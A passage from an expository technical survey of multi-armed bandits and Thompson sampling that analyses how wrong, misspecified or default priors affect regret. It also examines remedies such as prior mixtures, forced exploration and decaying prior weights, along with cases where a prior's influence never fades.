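Liu and Li follow the learner until $p_t$ rises to $1.5p$ or falls to $B$. While $p_t$ is between these values, the learner tries the uncertain arm often enough to make steady progress, so this phase takes at most about $1/(B\Delta^2)$ decisions on average. If $p_t$ falls to $B$, they assume the worst case, in which the learner loses $\Delta$ at every remaining decision. Lowering $B$ makes this outcome less likely but lengthens the phase. The best choice of $B$ gives a regret of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ for the phase. Liu and Li then repeat the argument starting from $1.5p$, and each later phase adds less regret than the one before.

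### A fixed gap

The worst-case gap shrinks as the horizon grows, as it does in the earlier bounds of order $\sqrt T$. For a fixed gap, a rough count of informative pulls gives a very different result.

Each pull of the uncertain arm raises the log odds of the true world by about $8\Delta^2$ on average. When the posterior probability of the true world is $q$, the learner makes about $1/q-1$ wrong choices for each such pull, and each wrong choice loses $\Delta$. Adding up these losses as $q$ rises from $p$ to 1 gives a total of about

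$$\frac{1/p-1}{8\Delta}.$$

This formula does not include the horizon. With $p=0.01$ and a gap of 0.05, the total loss is about 250, spread over roughly 5,000 wrong choices. Until it has made those choices, the learner loses nearly 0.05 at every decision. The worst-case gap is the one at which this total equals $\Delta T$, the loss from never learning.

| Decisions, T | Rough cost with gap fixed at 0.05 | Worst-case gap | Rough cost at the worst-case gap |
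|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.112 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 0.035 | 350 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 0.011 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.0035 | 3,500 |

The count describes a typical run and does not account for luck. By the martingale property, the posterior falls tenfold in about one run in ten and a hundredfold in about one in a hundred, and recovery then adds ten or a hundred times as much regret. Each level of fall adds about the same amount to average regret until the horizon ends the series, so the average still grows slowly, roughly as $\log T$, although regret in a typical run has stopped growing.

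Liu and Li simulated this bandit with a gap of 0.05 and 10,000 decisions, averaging over 2,000 runs for each of several values of $p$ between 0.001 and 0.1. Regret was close to proportional to $\sqrt{1/p}$, including in a version with five possible worlds. The chosen horizon may partly explain this. In the rough count, regret is proportional to $1/p$ for the larger values of $p$ and reaches the maximum of 500 for the smallest, so a square root fits the whole range fairly well.

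By the same counting, a confident prior loses far more when it is wrong than it saves when it is right. If the uncertain arm is in fact worse, a learner that starts 99% confident of this, instead of at even odds, saves about $\ln 99/(8\Delta)$ in reward over an unlimited horizon, which is about 11 for a gap of 0.05. If the arm is better, the learner typically loses about 245.

A prior with a small $p$ can still work well. For example, a uniform prior over a fine grid of possible worlds gives each a tiny probability, but Thompson sampling can do well with it because the worlds next to the true one have the same best arm. Liu and Li's worst cases do not assume that neighboring worlds share a best arm.

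### Slightly wrong priors over short horizons

Instead of asking how much probability the prior gives to one true world, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two whole priors. One is the distribution that problems actually come from, and the other is the one the learner uses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between them. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward of Thompson sampling by at most

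$$2T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound is $2H^2\varepsilon$ in the paper's notation, where $H$ is the horizon. It holds for any number of arms and any form of prior.

The proof compares two learners that differ only in their priors:

1. Given the same history, Thompson sampling chooses by drawing from the posterior. The learners' chances of choosing differently are therefore no larger than the distance between their posteriors.
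2. Data can drive the two posteriors further apart in some histories. But averaged over the histories that the correct learner would see, their distance is at most $2\varepsilon$.
3. Over $T$ decisions, the chance that the two learners ever part ways is at most $2T\varepsilon$.
4. Once they have parted, the misinformed learner can lose up to 1 at each decision, or $T$ in all.

The horizon appears twice in the bound because a longer run gives the learner more chances to go wrong and more time to lose reward as a result. For rules that draw $k$ worlds from the posterior and choose the arm with the highest value in any of them, the bound is $k$ times as large. The bound does not cover a greedy rule, whose choice can change after an arbitrarily small change in the posterior.

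In the worst case, the $T^2$ factor is unavoidable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which Thompson sampling loses about $T^2\varepsilon/2$, a quarter of the upper bound. A learner would lose the same amount if each decision had a chance $\varepsilon$ of spoiling all the remaining ones. The construction requires a long horizon, far more arms than decisions, and an $\varepsilon$ much smaller than $1/T$. A learner with only a few arms could presumably recover sooner.

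No learner can lose more than $T$ over $T$ decisions, so the bound is informative only if $T$ is less than $1/(2\varepsilon)$. At a distance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limits it to fewer than 50 decisions. For 10 decisions, it guarantees a loss of at most 2 out of a possible 10.

A distance of 0.01 is also a very small error. Shifting the mean of a normal prior on one arm by a fortieth of the prior's standard deviation is enough to produce it. In estimation, a shift of a full standard deviation never hurts on average, but it corresponds to a distance of 0.38, at which the bound guarantees nothing beyond the first decision. So the bound is a useful guarantee for nearly correct priors, but a prior with a larger error may still help.

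A prior can also reduce a learner's reward when its means are right but its correlations are wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks with six arms and only ten decisions each, where the arms formed two groups of three with highly correlated means. One learner estimated the prior means from earlier tasks but assumed that the arms were independent. Another also estimated the correlations. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the second learner earned nearly as much reward per task as one that knew the true prior, while the first learner's reward levelled off well below that.

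Learning a prior accurately enough for long tasks takes a lot of data. In the guarantees that Simchowitz and colleagues give for beta and normal priors, the number of earlier tasks needed to learn the prior to within an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If each task is twice as long, $\varepsilon$ must be a quarter as large to keep the same limit on the loss, which takes 16 times as many earlier tasks.

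### A grain of truth

A more optimistic argument for long horizons is that the data should eventually lead the learner to the best arm, as long as the prior gives the true world some probability, however small. Researchers call this condition a "grain of truth".

Gopalan, Mannor and Mansour (2013), in *Thompson Sampling for Complex Online Problems*, make it precise for a prior over finitely many possible worlds, one of which is true. They also assume that there are finitely many actions and possible observations, and that every observation has some minimum probability in every world. For large enough $T$, the number of wrong choices is then, with high probability, at most

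$$B + C\log T,$$

where $B$ does not depend on $T$. The weights in the prior affect only $B$. The growth rate $C$ depends on which worlds the prior allows and how well the rewards distinguish them.

The true world cannot fit the data badly for long, so its posterior probability stays above some fixed fraction of its prior probability. Thompson sampling keeps choosing the best arm at least that often, so any world that makes wrong predictions about that arm's rewards soon loses posterior probability. Other false worlds predict the best arm's rewards correctly but predict too high a reward for another arm. The learner must try that other arm to rule them out, which produces the $\log T$ term.

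In the two-world bandit with a poor prior, the false world makes wrong predictions about the best arm, so the $\log T$ term disappears and the number of wrong choices is bounded with high probability, as the rough count suggests. Gopalan and colleagues think that a large $B$ is mostly an artefact of their proof, and their simulations show almost no such constant. But a badly wrong prior does produce a large constant, about 5,000 wrong choices in a typical run when $p=0.01$ and the gap is 0.05.

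Simchowitz and colleagues object that this is of little help to a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. The grain-of-truth result is useful when the learner has time to recover, and their own bound is useful when the prior is almost right. In these examples, neither result is very informative for horizons between about 50 and several thousand decisions, where how much a wrong prior hurts depends on the particular problem. In the simulations with noisy priors and many arms, for instance, priors with fairly large errors still helped a lot.

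Every world the learner considers can also be wrong, so that the prior contains no grain of truth. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses this case, in which the prior's influence can be permanent.

### Hedging the prior

The simplest protection is to mix the informative prior with a vague one. Suppose a forecaster puts 90% weight on Beta(8,2) and 10% on the uniform prior. Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the prior that better predicts the data. The mixture's density is at least a tenth of the uniform density everywhere, so its total log loss is at most $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats higher than the uniform prior's. Its density is also at least nine tenths of Beta(8,2)'s, so its total log loss is at most 0.11 nats higher than that of Beta(8,2) alone.

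| True rate | Lifetime saving of Beta(8,2) over the uniform prior, in nats | Lifetime saving of the mixture, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | −2.65 | −1.81 |
| 0.05 | −16.7 | −2.3 |

Hedging against a wrong prior sacrifices more in a bandit problem. If the learner that gives only a 1% probability to the uncertain arm being better mixes its prior (80% weight) with even odds (20% weight), that probability rises to 10.8%. By the rough count, the typical loss from being wrong then drops from about 250 to 21, but the lifetime gain from being right also drops, from about 11 to 5.

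A heavy-tailed prior has a similar effect. The pull of a normal prior on the estimate keeps growing with the distance between the prior mean and the data, whereas the pull of a heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t-distribution, eventually weakens. Suppose a normal prior of strength 10 has a mean that is two noise standard deviations from the truth. After 10 observations, it typically shifts the estimate by one noise standard deviation. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale shifts the most probable value by only about 0.2 noise standard deviations. The drawbacks are that updating is no longer as simple as adding counts, and that the data override a correct prior more easily when the truth lies in its tails.

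*Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) compares normal, t-distributed, exponential and beta priors in simulations of repeated decisions. Heavy-tailed and asymmetric priors made early regret more variable, but long-run regret grew at the same rate under all four. Because the comparison concerns the shape of the prior, it is little evidence of how much heavy tails help when a prior is confidently wrong.

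### Forcing the learner to explore

Another option is to keep the prior unchanged and make the learner choose at random now and then. Suppose the 1% learner in the two-world bandit picks an arm at random in one decision out of ten. It then tries the uncertain arm at least 5% of the time, and by the rough count its typical cost is about 90 instead of 250.

But the random choices continue after the learner has found the better arm. The learner loses an average of 0.0025 per decision to them, or 25 over 10,000 decisions and 250 over 100,000. The loss over 100,000 decisions is as large as the wrong prior would have caused. Designers can reduce the rate of exploration over time, but they need some idea of how quickly the learner will find the better arm.

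Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general, and suggest adding methods that other bandit algorithms use to enforce exploration. They say it is an open question whether the modified algorithm would still benefit fully from a good prior.

### A prior weight that decays

Designers can also reduce the prior's weight on a schedule. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) does this in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate. It is typically used to choose the settings for training a neural network, where each evaluation is a complete training run and researchers can often do fewer than 50. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, scores every candidate input by how promising it is, and evaluates the one with the highest score.

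Practitioners often have a good idea of which settings work. πBO lets them express it as a distribution $\pi(x)$ over the location of the best input. At evaluation $n$, it multiplies the usual score by

$$\pi(x)^{\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ expresses the user's confidence. The exponent tends to zero, so the factor tends to one for every candidate. Under Bayes' rule a prior fades by itself as evidence accumulates. Here the prior multiplies a fresh score at each step, so a bad one would slow the search permanently if its weight stayed the same.

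Hvarfner and colleagues prove that, for one common score, the worst-case loss after $n$ evaluations is at most

$$\left(\frac{\max\pi}{\min\pi}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

times the worst-case loss without the prior. This factor tends to one, so the prior does not change the long-run rate. The guarantee requires $\pi$ to be positive everywhere, which is another form of the grain of truth.

In the experiments, $\beta$ is a tenth of the planned number of evaluations. If the prior's highest density is 1,000 times its lowest, the factor is 1,000 after a tenth of the search, about 4 halfway through, and about 2 at the end. The early part of the search therefore has almost no protection from a wrong prior. A smaller $\beta$ would protect it better, but would also make less use of a good prior.

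πBO was tested on three benchmark problems, with 100 evaluations and 20 runs each. With informative priors, it stayed up to ten times closer to the optimum than ordinary Bayesian optimisation that started at the prior's most probable point. With a narrow prior in the worst region of the search space, it recovered to about the same result as the ordinary method. On an image-classification task, πBO with a prior centred on published default settings did better after 4 evaluations than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50.

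A follow-up study, *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Fehring, Wever and colleagues, 2025), found recovery less reliable. Its method lets users supply new priors during the search, and each prior's influence decays from the time it is supplied. Deliberately misleading priors worsened the results of both πBO and the new method. Over 500 evaluations, both recovered when the underlying model was a Gaussian process, a smooth model that tracks its own uncertainty. When it was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, decay alone was not enough for them to recover.

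Fehring and colleagues therefore added a check. Before accepting a prior, their method samples some candidates from it and others from around the best setting so far, then uses the model to compare how promising the two groups are. If the prior's candidates are less promising by too wide a margin, the method rejects the prior. This greatly improved results with misleading priors in every test problem but one, where the check often failed to recognise them. Results with good priors were slightly worse. On two problems the method was too cautious and did worse than πBO until the user supplied a second prior.

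Such a check needs some data to compare the prior with, so it cannot protect the first decisions. The researchers in both studies also used largely artificial priors in their benchmark tests, placed at known distances from good settings. It is harder to say how often real users' priors are as bad as the misleading ones.

### Why favouring one arm costs the others

Every remedy so far gives up some of the benefit of a good prior. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that, in a bandit, part of this loss is unavoidable in the worst case for any rule, Bayesian or not.

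Let $B_i$ be the most that a rule can lose, on any problem, compared with always choosing arm $i$. A company might want this number to be especially small for its existing strategy. For normal noise with variance 1 and gaps of at most 1, Lattimore shows that the achievable values are, apart from constant factors, those that satisfy

$$B_i \ge \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{T}{B_j}$$

for every arm, with no $B_i$ having to exceed $T$. With two arms, this means that $B_1B_2$ must be at least $T$. Over 10,000 decisions, a rule that treats the arms equally can achieve 100 for each, ignoring constants. Reducing the figure for the first arm to 10 raises the other to 1,000. If the first is constant as the horizon grows, the other must grow linearly.

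Detecting that the second arm is better by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials of it. If that arm is instead worse by $\Delta$, those trials lose about $1/\Delta$ in total. A rule that may lose only $B_1$ when the first arm is best therefore can't test for gaps smaller than about $1/B_1$. If the second arm is better by that amount, the gap goes undetected and the rule loses about $T/B_1$ over $T$ trials.

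Liu and Li's rates for Thompson sampling fit this trade-off. If the prior gives one world probability $p$ and the other $1-p$, the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ when the first is true and $\sqrt{pT}$ when the second is. The product of these rates is $T$ for every $p$. Changing the prior therefore moves Thompson sampling along Lattimore's frontier, and Liu and Li conjecture that no rule can do better in this bandit.

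A wrong prior does much less harm when the learner sees the rewards of all the options, including those it didn't choose, because it can then check an option without choosing it. Regret relative to option $i$ can then be kept to order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\rho_i)}$, where $\rho_i$ is the option's prior weight. Cutting that weight from 50% to 1% increases this bound by a factor of only about 2.6. In Liu and Li's bandit, the same cut increases the worst-case rate by a factor of about 7, and the gap widens rapidly for smaller weights.

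Lattimore simulated a rule that favours some arms and a version that treats all arms equally, with about 10,000 runs of 5,000 decisions per setting. With two arms, the rule with a favourite did clearly better when that arm was best and clearly worse otherwise. With ten arms favoured to different degrees, it did better when either of the two most favoured arms was best and worse when any of the other eight was.

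Relying on an assumption about how a problem works can similarly increase regret if the assumption is wrong. *Causal Bandits* (2024) studies learners that can use extra observations if a certain causal structure holds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the product of a learner's worst-case regret when the structure holds and its worst-case regret when it doesn't must be at least $KT$. With $K = 100$ arms and $T = 10{,}000$ decisions, a rule that guarantees regret of at most 200 when the structure holds can guarantee no better than about 5,000 when it doesn't.

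These are worst cases at a given horizon. On a fixed problem, the long-run regret from a wrong prior can be much lower. Lattimore also gives a biased version of the standard upper-confidence rule. Unless the bias is extreme, its regret on any fixed problem eventually grows at the same logarithmic rate as the unbiased rule's, even when the best arm is one it did not favour.

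## When does a prior's influence never fade?

A learner can correct a wrong prior only with data that bear on the mistake. In a bandit problem, the prior helps to determine which data the learner collects. If the learner stops choosing an arm, its belief about that arm stops changing, however long the horizon is.

### A safe arm and a risky arm

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky arm gives 1 or 0, and the learner's prior for its success rate is Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3. The true rate is 0.7. A greedy learner compares 0.5 with 1/3 and chooses the safe arm. It learns nothing from this choice because it already knows the safe arm's reward, so it makes the same choice at every later decision. Its expected loss is 0.2 per decision, or 200 over a thousand decisions and 200,000 over a million. The prior is weak, with a strength of only 3, and two successes would raise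 the estimate to 0.6, but the learner never tries the risky arm.

The same thing happens when the prior is correct. If success rates come from Beta(1,2), the risky arm beats the safe one in a quarter of problems. The greedy learner still chooses the safe arm in all of them, so its Bayesian regret grows by about 0.042 per decision forever.

Thompson sampling escapes this deadlock because it tries the risky arm with the probability that the arm is better. Under Beta(1,2), the probability that the risky arm's success rate exceeds 0.5 is $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$, so the learner tries it with probability 0.25 at the first decision. A success raises that probability to 0.5 and a failure lowers it to 0.125, but it never reaches zero, so the trials continue until the data outweigh the prior. Forced exploration would also end the deadlock. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) proves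 the general condition for a model with one safe and one risky arm, which is that beliefs converge to the truth if and only if the learner spends an unlimited amount of time on the risky arm.

Some problems are easy enough that even a greedy learner cannot get stuck. In *Greedy Algorithms for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) identify these problems for any finite set of possible reward patterns. Roughly, greedy learning succeeds when the average reward of each inferior arm, combined with what the learner knows about the problem, is enough to show that another arm is better. The safe arm above fails this test because its payment of 0.5 is compatible with the risky arm being better or worse. They also show that any reasonable algorithm succeeds when the condition holds, so the success is due to the problem rather than the greedy rule.

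In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (2009), Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis study a case in which all arms depend on a single unknown number. For example, a shop may know how many units it would sell at a price near zero but not how quickly sales fall as the price rises. Sales at any price then reveal something about that rate. Mersereau and colleagues prove that the learner's estimate converges to the truth under every rule for choosing arms. If one arm does not depend on the unknown number, this guarantee no longer holds.

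### Optimal learners that stop learning

Like a greedy learner, one that plans ahead perfectly can settle on the worse arm for good, an outcome called incomplete learning. *On Learning and Information Acquisition with Respect to Future* describes a 1974 model by the economist Michael Rothschild, in which a firm that sets prices without knowing demand may settle on a price it would reject if it knew demand. Two shops with identical customers could therefore end up charging different prices permanently. Brezzi and Lai (2000) extended the result to a general class of bandits in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*.

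The cause is discounting. A learner with discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the value of a reward $t$ decisions from now by $\gamma^t$. One unit of reward at every decision, forever, is then worth only $1/(1-\gamma)$, which caps the value of information. Trying a doubtful arm gives up immediate reward. As evidence against the arm accumulates, this loss grows, while the expected benefit of finding out that the arm is good after all shrinks towards zero. When the loss exceeds the benefit, the optimal learner stops trying the arm. Its belief about the arm then no longer changes, so it never has a reason to start again.

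In the safe-arm example, an optimal learner tries the risky arm only if its discount factor is above about 0.90. Suppose the factor is 0.95 and the first trial fails. The learner then has a Beta(1,3) posterior with a mean of 0.25, so it would lose 0.25 in expected reward by trying again. Knowing the arm's true rate would be worth only about 0.31, and one more trial would reveal far less than that. The learner therefore gives up on the risky arm, even though it is better than the safe one.

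| Discount factor | Value of one unit per decision, forever | Earliest point at which the optimal learner gives up | Chance of this if the true rate is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | before the first trial | 100% |
| 0.95 | 20 | after one failure | 30% |
| 0.99 | 100 | after two failures in a row | 9% |

Later runs of bad luck add to these probabilities. With a factor of 0.95, the learner ends up on the safe arm about 40% of the time.

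Mersereau and colleagues prove the same result for normal rewards when one arm has a known mean. They show that an unlucky sequence of rewards can bring the learner to a state where the expected gain from exploring is smaller than the immediate loss. The learner may then retire to the known arm even though another is better. Patience makes this less likely, but the probability stays positive while the discount factor is below one. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, note that for independent arms the probability is positive at any level of discounting. They still use discounted reward as their criterion, describing it as more standard in economics. The alternative they set aside favours rules that eventually learn enough to stop losing reward, and only then considers how fast they learn and how much reward they lose while learning.

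Incomplete learning is therefore not a mistake by the learner's own standard, but it means that an optimal policy may never identify the best arm. This result depends on discounting. If the learner values all future rewards equally and the horizon is unlimited, even a small chance that another arm is better is worth investigating.

Short horizons can also produce permanent failure when many decision-makers share one stream of data. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), each new agent controls a fixed number of decisions, sees all earlier results, and acts optimally for its own episode. With one decision per episode, every agent is greedy. Longer episodes let agents explore for their own benefit, but for any fixed episode length, there is still a positive probability in typical problems that the group fails to learn which arm is best. When this happens, data keeps accumulating,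 but no agent has a long enough horizon to justify the trial that would help its successors.

### Knowledge that keeps paying

A prior's benefit can last, just as its harm can. For a fixed smooth prior, a learner without the prior matches, to leading order, the best learner that has it. This result fails if the prior rules out the possibilities that make continued exploration necessary.

Suppose the learner knows that the best arm's mean is exactly $\mu^*$ and that every other arm is worse by at least $\varepsilon$, but not which arm is best. An ordinary learner that has found an arm with mean 0.6 can never be sure that a neglected arm does not have mean 0.65, so it must keep checking, which adds regret that grows as $\log T$. A learner that knows $\mu^*=0.6$ can stop checking, because no arm can be better. If the arm's average settles at 0.5 instead, the learner knows to try another. Playing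 an inferior arm therefore reveals that it is inferior, as in the condition for greedy learning.

Bubeck and Liu prove that Thompson sampling exploits this knowledge fully. With two arms, normal noise of variance 1 and a known gap $\Delta$, its regret never exceeds

$$\Delta+\frac{578}{\Delta},$$

however long it runs. With more arms, known $\mu^*$ and a known minimum gap $\varepsilon$, the limit for a version of the rule is a sum over the inferior arms, in which an arm with gap $\Delta_i$ contributes

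$$\frac{80}{\Delta_i}+\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\ln\frac{\Delta_i}{\varepsilon}+\Delta_i.$$

The minimum gap enters only through a logarithm, so a cautious guess at it costs little.

The constant 578 is far from tight. For a gap of 0.2, the bound is about 2,890, while Lai and Robbins's formula for a learner without this knowledge gives only 69 at a thousand decisions and 138 at a million. On the proven bounds alone, the informed learner would not have lower regret at any realistic horizon. A direct approximation is more useful. In the two-armed problem, the log odds of the correct answer drift upwards by $\Delta^2/2$ per decision with a variance of $\Delta^2$. Adding up the probability of a wrong choice along this path gives a lifetime regret of about $2.8/\Delta$ for Thompson sampling, or 14 for a gap of 0.2.

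The total saving is then roughly 55 at a thousand decisions, 124 at a million and 193 at a billion. The relative saving also rises, from about 80% to 93%. Only the marginal saving shrinks, roughly as $10/T$, which is slow enough that the total grows without limit.

Knowing how the arms are related can have the same effect. In Mersereau and colleagues' model with a single unknown number, a greedy rule has bounded regret on any fixed problem, while the regret of a rule that treats the arms as independent grows as $\log T$. Averaged over a smooth prior, the greedy rule's regret grows as $\log T$, which is slower than Lai's $\log^2T$. The two results are consistent because Lai assumes that an arm's mean remains uncertain even after the learner knows the others. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* traces bounded regret to work by Lai and Robbins in 1984,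 and mentions later cases in which the learner sees a useful fact before each choice.

### Truths that the prior excludes

The knowledge in Bubeck and Liu's problem is powerful because it gives zero probability to most worlds. If the true world is one of them, no amount of data can raise its probability above zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data.

A prior's influence can persist even when the learner has no choice of arms. Suppose a learner's prior for a click rate is uniform between 0.6 and 1, and the true rate is 0.4. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates at 0.6, the permitted value closest to the truth in relative entropy, so the estimate's error never falls below 0.2. If the learner can also choose a safe arm with a reward of 0.5, it keeps choosing the arm with an average reward of 0.4, no matter how much evidence it gathers about that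 arm.

When choices affect the data, a prior that excludes the truth can also keep the learner from settling at all. Take a learner that considers only two models of two Bernoulli arms, both of them wrong:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean under model 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mean under model 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

When the learner believes model 1, it chooses A, but A's actual rewards fit model 2 better. As its belief moves to model 2, it starts choosing B, whose rewards fit model 1 exactly. Under Thompson sampling, each choice of A lowers the log odds of model 1 by about 0.20 on average, and each choice of B raises them by about 0.19. These changes must balance in the long run, so the learner chooses the better arm only about 49% of the time and keeps losing about 0.05 per decision. The initial odds between the two models do not affect this long-run average, but the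 loss never fades because the prior rules out every other model, including the true one.

With different numbers, the starting weights affect the probability of a permanent mistake. Suppose A pays 0.4 and B pays 0.6. Model 1 is right about A but predicts 0.3 for B, and model 2 is right about B but predicts 0.5 for A. A learner that gives more weight to model 1 chooses A, sees the payoff it predicted, and may stay there forever, losing 0.2 per decision. A learner that gives more weight to model 2 is likely to stay with B.

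Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify what can happen to Thompson sampling with two models. Its beliefs either converge to one model or keep fluctuating while their distribution settles down. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) identifies the actions to which behaviour can converge. Such an action must be optimal under whichever of the learner's models best fit the data that the action itself produces. This condition defines a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and the result requires a slightly stronger version of it. The paper also shows that when such an action is strictly the best one, some initial beliefs make it an almost certain outcome.

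### Quantities that the data cannot identify

A prior can include the truth and still keep its influence if different values of an unknown quantity predict exactly the same data. Suppose an advertisement's score is the sum of an effect from its headline and an effect from its image, and the site always shows the two together. A learner's priors for the effects are independent and normal, with equal variances and means of 3 for the headline and 1 for the image. If the scores average 6, the posterior means approach 4 and 2, because the learner divides the unexpected 2 points equally. If the prior means were reversed, the posterior means would approach 2 and 4 with the same scores.

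Both learners predict every future score of this advertisement equally well. But if the site can keep only the headline or the image, they will disagree about which to keep, and more data of the same kind cannot settle the disagreement. The merging of opinions applies only to predictions, so it does not rule this out.

The remedy is to change what the learner observes, for example by showing the headline with another image. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) shows that, for quantities the data can identify, the learner always has a policy that finds the truth and comes as close as desired to the best achievable reward. Other policies that come just as close behave very differently in the limit, so a nearly optimal reward record is little evidence that the learner's beliefs are correct.

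Sometimes the data do depend on the quantity of interest, but also on something else. In *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, Li, Luo and Zhang (2022) analyse learners that see information about each case before choosing, when hidden factors distort the relation between choices and rewards. The resulting biased estimates influence the next choices, and therefore the data behind later estimates. They call this a "self-fulfilling bias" and correct for it with instrumental variables, which influence the choice but affect the reward only through that choice.

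### Infinitely many unknowns

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem requires a fixed, finite number of parameters. If every new observation adds parameters, the prior's influence can grow as fast as that of the data.

Suppose a laboratory weighs each of many objects twice on the same scale, without knowing the objects' weights or the variance of the scale's errors. Each object adds two measurements and one more unknown weight. The estimate of the error variance converges to the true value with a uniform prior for each weight, but to half that value with Jeffreys' prior for all the unknowns together. For $n$ objects and error standard deviation $\sigma$, Jeffreys' density is proportional to $\sigma^{-(n+1)}$. Each extra object therefore adds another factor of $1/\sigma$, which pulls the estimate towards smaller errors as strongly at the thousandth object as at the first. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth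 Scott described the underlying difficulty in 1948.

The number of unknowns can also be infinite from the start, as when the learner doesn't know the shape of a distribution. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published a well-known example in 1986. A learner estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape from independent observations, using a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions, for the shape. For some true shapes, the posterior never settles on the right centre, although the prior does not exclude the truth in any obvious way. Different combinations of centre and shape can account for the same data, and the prior over shapes continues to affect which combination the learner finds most probable.

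### Default priors that ruin the average

People often choose a default prior so that it will have as little influence as possible. In *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, Honda and Takemura (2013) show that such a prior can change the long-run growth rate of regret. They study arms with normal rewards whose means and variances are unknown, and compare priors with density proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-1-\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to small variances.

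| Prior | α | Long-run regret of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the variance | −1 | best possible logarithmic rate |
| Uniform in the standard deviation | −½ | best possible logarithmic rate |
| Reference prior | 0 | misses the best possible rate |
| Jeffreys' prior | ½ | grows as a power of $T$ |

For the last two rows, Honda and Takemura make the problem easier by telling the learner everything about the inferior arm. It still fails.

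The problem arises when the better arm's first two rewards are low and, by chance, almost equal. Suppose the better arm has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the other arm has a known mean of 0, and the better arm's first two rewards are −0.30 and −0.31. With Jeffreys' prior, the learner estimates that the better arm has a tiny variance and a mean very close to −0.305, so it will try that arm again only about once in 15,000 decisions.

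A rough calculation shows why this rare accident dominates expected regret. The probability that the first two rewards differ by less than $d$ is proportional to $d$, and a difference of $d$ makes the wait for another trial proportional to $1/d^2$. The wait therefore outlasts the horizon $T$ if the difference is below about $1/\sqrt T$. This happens with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and causes regret proportional to $T$, so it adds about $\sqrt T$ to expected regret.

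More initial trials would reduce the problem under Jeffreys' prior but not eliminate it. With five initial rewards, the chance that all of them fall within $d$ of each other is proportional to $d^4$, but the learner is also more certain, so the wait becomes proportional to $1/d^5$. Expected regret still grows at about $T^{1/5}$. Under the prior that is uniform in the variance, the wait after five rewards is proportional only to $1/d^2$, so its average is finite.

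Honda and Takemura stress that the default priors are not necessarily bad, because they perform well in most runs. A designer who cares about typical performance may accept the risk, but one who cares about average performance should not. Jeffreys' prior is also not always risky. Thompson sampling with either Jeffreys' prior or a uniform prior attains the best possible rate on Bernoulli arms, which have only one unknown each.

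### Misleading early rewards

Early data act as a prior for everything that follows, so bad early data can do the same damage as a bad prior. For example, a greedy learner might try two arms once each and then always choose the one with the higher observed success rate. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.5, there is a 10% chance that the better arm fails on its first try and the other succeeds. The learner then never returns to the better arm, because that arm's observed rate stays at zero and the other's never falls to zero.

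Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2020), in *Bandits with adversarial scaling*, tested Thompson sampling on the same two arms, except that neither arm gave any reward in the first 25 rounds. They ran it for another 30,000 rounds and averaged the results over 100 runs. The early rounds without reward had a long-lasting effect on regret. Such rounds could come from an attacker whose bots never click, or from a new product that customers do not trust yet.

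The beta distribution shows why so few rounds can matter for so long. By the end of the drought, each arm has about 12 failures, and a uniform prior has become roughly Beta(1,13). If the 0.5 arm recovers first, as it does in some runs, the probability that a draw for the other arm exceeds 0.5 is $0.5^{13}$, or about one in 8,200. That probability rises to about one in 1,100 after the other arm's first success and one in 270 after its second. The learner can spend some 10,000 decisions on the wrong arm, losing an average of 0.3 in reward each time, before it starts choosing the better one regularly.

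Thompson sampling eventually recovers, but a longer run of empty rounds can delay this indefinitely. Lykouris and colleagues also tried ten million empty rounds, after which all but two of the algorithms they tested did badly. One of the two successful algorithms compares arms using the total reward collected so far as its measure of evidence. Empty rounds add nothing to that total, so they don't count as evidence. The other adapts its learning rate to the rewards instead of the number of rounds.

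### Worlds that change

A correct prior whose total value is normally finite can stay useful forever if the world keeps changing, because each change brings back the cold start. Suppose a learner estimates a mean that jumps to a fresh draw from the same distribution after every 100 observations, and the learner knows when the jumps happen. A correct prior of strength 10 reduces total squared error by $2.83\,\sigma^2$ in each period of 100 observations. Over 10,000 observations, the reduction is $283\,\sigma^2$, compared with $2.93\,\sigma^2$ if the mean never changes. The prior removes about 55% of the total squared error however many periods there are, while with a fixed mean that share has fallen to 30% by 10,000 observations.

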